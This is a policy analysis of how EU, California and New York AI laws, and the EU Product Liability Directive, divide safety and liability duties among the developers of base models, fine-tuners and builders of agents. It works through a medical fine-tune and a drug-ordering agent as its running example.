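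A covered modifier would have to register and then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that the modifier has taken effective measures against the risk. For modifications that use a lot of compute, the paper suggests starting at about 10% of the compute threshold that brings original models under regulation. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1,200 times the compute of the medical fine-tune.

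The word "knowingly" weakens this scheme, because a fine-tuner that skips the retest doesn't know that its model now refuses less. An authority could argue that published experiments give every fine-tuner reason to expect weaker refusals, but the third question would then cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a regulated model.

Waiting for evidence of harm is also risky. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Many derivatives can't be traced, so the count could stay low even if they do a lot of harm. For risks that could kill many people, waiting for the first clear case would mean acting too late.

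### California's two bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed duties on both original developers and the largest modifiers. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tune of such a model would have counted as a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

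Smaller fine-tunes would have been "covered model derivatives", a category that also included unmodified copies. The July 2024 version of the bill, which Foley & Lardner (2024) describe, would have barred anyone from releasing a covered model or a derivative for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would also have given the state's attorney general access to the developer's unredacted safety protocol.

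The compute condition would have decided nearly every case. At the efficiency of the Apertus run, 3 × 10²⁵ operations take about 27 million GPU-hours, which would cost more than $50 million at an assumed $2 per hour. The cost condition would have exempted a modifier only if computing became about five times cheaper. The compute threshold was fixed, so its strictness depended on the base model. It was 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's one third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as many.

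Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, he then set up a working group whose recommendations guided a successor, SB 53. He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), published in the legislation database AGORA, defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", and that definition seems to require that the developer itself used more than 10²⁶ operations.

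Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total is above the threshold, but if each company counts only the compute it used itself, neither is a frontier developer and nobody is responsible under the law for the resulting frontier model. A court might read the definition more broadly, since it refers back to a total that includes the original run.

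A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. The framework must explain how the developer determines whether a modification is substantial, so each large developer decides which modifications require a new report. None of the ten topics the framework must cover concerns what other companies might lawfully do to the model.

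Even very large modifications fall below this threshold. By a rough estimate, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, less than half of California's minimum. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, the 8-billion-parameter student described earlier would cost about $250,000 to train, a twentieth of that amount. The rule would therefore have applied only to large distillation projects.

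The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, also required developers to explain how they tested whether others could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model. This requirement is similar to what Williams and colleagues recommend for original developers.

Neither provision survived the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul required as a condition of signing the act on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, S8828, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article and adopts California's definitions of frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations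 (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final version leaves out distilled models and drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

Companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets higher fines, up to $3 million for repeat violations.

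### Whether federal law will replace these rules

Congress could preempt, or override, both state laws. A White House executive order from late 2025 targeted such laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Members of Congress drafted at least two replacements in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

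The state laws still stood in early December. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) governs who pays after an injury. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state applies it through national law. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

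Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product-safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk.

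The medical fine-tune would probably meet both conditions. It turns a general assistant into a source of medical answers, which creates the hazard of a wrong dose. The AI Act's one-third rule determines who must document a model and wasn't written to decide who compensates patients, though a court could decide that it already sets a threshold. The fine-tuner may also be a manufacturer because it developed the medical model and supplies it under its own name. It could therefore be liable for an injury even though it used only 1/2,500 of the compute that would make it a provider under the AI Act.

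A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A company that fits new brakes to a car could use this defence if the airbag later failed. It would be hard to use after full fine-tuning, which changes weights throughout the model. The fine-tuner would need to show that the base model already made the same mistake, and the best evidence would be a side-by-side retest of both models done before release.

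The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the base developer is a public institution that gives its model away, a patient could not claim against it under the directive. The agent builder would still be liable for a defect that came from the base model, because it put that model into a commercial product.

### The example under each rule

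The table applies each rule to the 70-billion-parameter base model, its medical fine-tune and the ordering agent.

| Rule | Status | Who must assess | Who is liable for an injury | Who has no duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Nobody | Left to tort law | All three companies |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Left to tort law | All three |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Nobody | Left to tort law | All three |
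| EU AI Act | Model rules in force; high-risk duties postponed | Agent builder, if the agent is high-risk | Left to other laws | Fine-tuner, as a model provider |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Nobody | Agent builder; also the fine-tuner and base developer if they supplied their models commercially | Non-commercial open-source developers |
| Williams and colleagues | Proposal | Nobody, if the regime covers only the most capable models | Left to tort law | All three |

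The American rules don't apply because the base model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of the minimum. If it had taken 2 × 10²⁶, SB 1047 would have treated the small medical fine-tune as a derivative and kept the original developer responsible for it. At that scale, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would require the base developer to report on its own model, but the fine-tuner and the agent builder would still have no duty.

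Even then, the two state laws would not cover the example's main hazard, an agent sending one patient the wrong medicine, because it falls outside their definition of catastrophic risk. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain serious crimes or loss of control.

### What each company doesn't know

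A duty to assess is of little use if the company that holds it lacks the necessary information. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical text may not realise which safeguards this could weaken if it doesn't know how the base developer trained the model to refuse requests. It knows even less if it fine-tunes the model through someone else's servers, because it can't inspect the weights.

The original developer can't foresee everything that others will do with the model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The original developer could not have made that inventory for the ordering agent, because the agent didn't exist yet.

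In her signing statement for New York's RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated company could describe the limits of its own knowledge. The reporting section of the amending bill omits that sentence, but another section lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

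**Documentation duties** are the cheapest remedy. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers add to the original developer's documents instead of writing new ones. This works only if the original developer has to share them. They also borrow two ideas from food regulation. American makers of food additives must print directions that keep users within safe limits, and a law could similarly require base developers to publish their assumptions about how their models will be used. EU food businesses must record their suppliers and customers. If the fine-tuner and the agent builder kept such records, a warning about the base model could reach the hospital.

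**Contract terms** can add duties that the law does not impose. The agent builder could require the fine-tuner to share its retest results, give notice before each update and help investigate incidents. An indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover the other's losses, can determine which company ultimately pays for an injury, although under the Product Liability Directive no contract can reduce what the patient may claim. Contracts work best between companies that deal with each other directly. A base developer whose model anyone can download can rely only on its licence, and will rarely find out when someone breaks the terms.

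**Outside assessors** could examine information that a developer won't share with its customers. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires an outside audit, though large developers must report how far outsiders were involved in their assessments. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would provide for a "third party verifier" to check whether a large developer follows its own framework. The developer would hire the verifier, and the framework need not cover modification by others, so the check would do little to help a fine-tuner. An assessor that promised confidentiality could help more by reading the base developer's training records and telling modifiers which assessment results their changes are likely to invalidate.

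### Choosing a trigger

A law that covers only some modifiers needs a trigger that is hard to dodge. Williams and colleagues rate fifteen possible criteria. The table adapts and extends their ratings of compute, cost, type of training data and gain in capability, and adds a trigger based on use, which they don't rate:

| Trigger | Can the modifier tell in advance? | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way round it | Does it catch the example? |
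|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, roughly | Only with the company's logs | Stop just below the limit, or split the work between companies | No |
| Cost | Roughly, but prices change | Only with the company's accounts | Stop just below the limit, or use cheaper hardware | No |
| Type of training data | Yes | Only with access to the data | Label the data as something else | Perhaps; medical text overlaps with weapons-related biology |
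| Gain in capability | No, only after training | Yes, with access to the model | Use a weak or very small test | Perhaps; medical knowledge may rise |
| Use | Yes, for a planned product | Yes, if the product is on sale | Describe the product's purpose too narrowly | Yes, for the dosing agent |

Compute and cost are easy for a modifier to measure but hard for anyone else to verify. Triggers based on them also miss cheap fine-tunes that weaken refusals. Their advantage is that companies can tell before they start whether the law will apply, and hobbyists can be sure they won't be covered.

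A capability trigger tracks risk more closely, and an authority with access to the model can repeat the test. But modifiers have to train and test the model before knowing whether the duty applies. They also have a reason to test badly, so the authority would have to specify the benchmarks and the number of questions. A trigger based only on capability would miss a model that has gained no new abilities but has stopped refusing harmful requests.

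Use is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, because they can buy the agent and see what it does. The builder might call its product a stock-keeping tool while customers use it to choose doses, but sales material, logs and complaints would tend to reveal this. The trigger works badly for the fine-tuner, which may not know what its customers will build, and for in-house agents that nobody outside the company sees.

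SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions that determine when the law applies by 1 January 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The current compute threshold is simple and lets developers tell in advance whether they will be covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, especially when two companies have each done part of the training.
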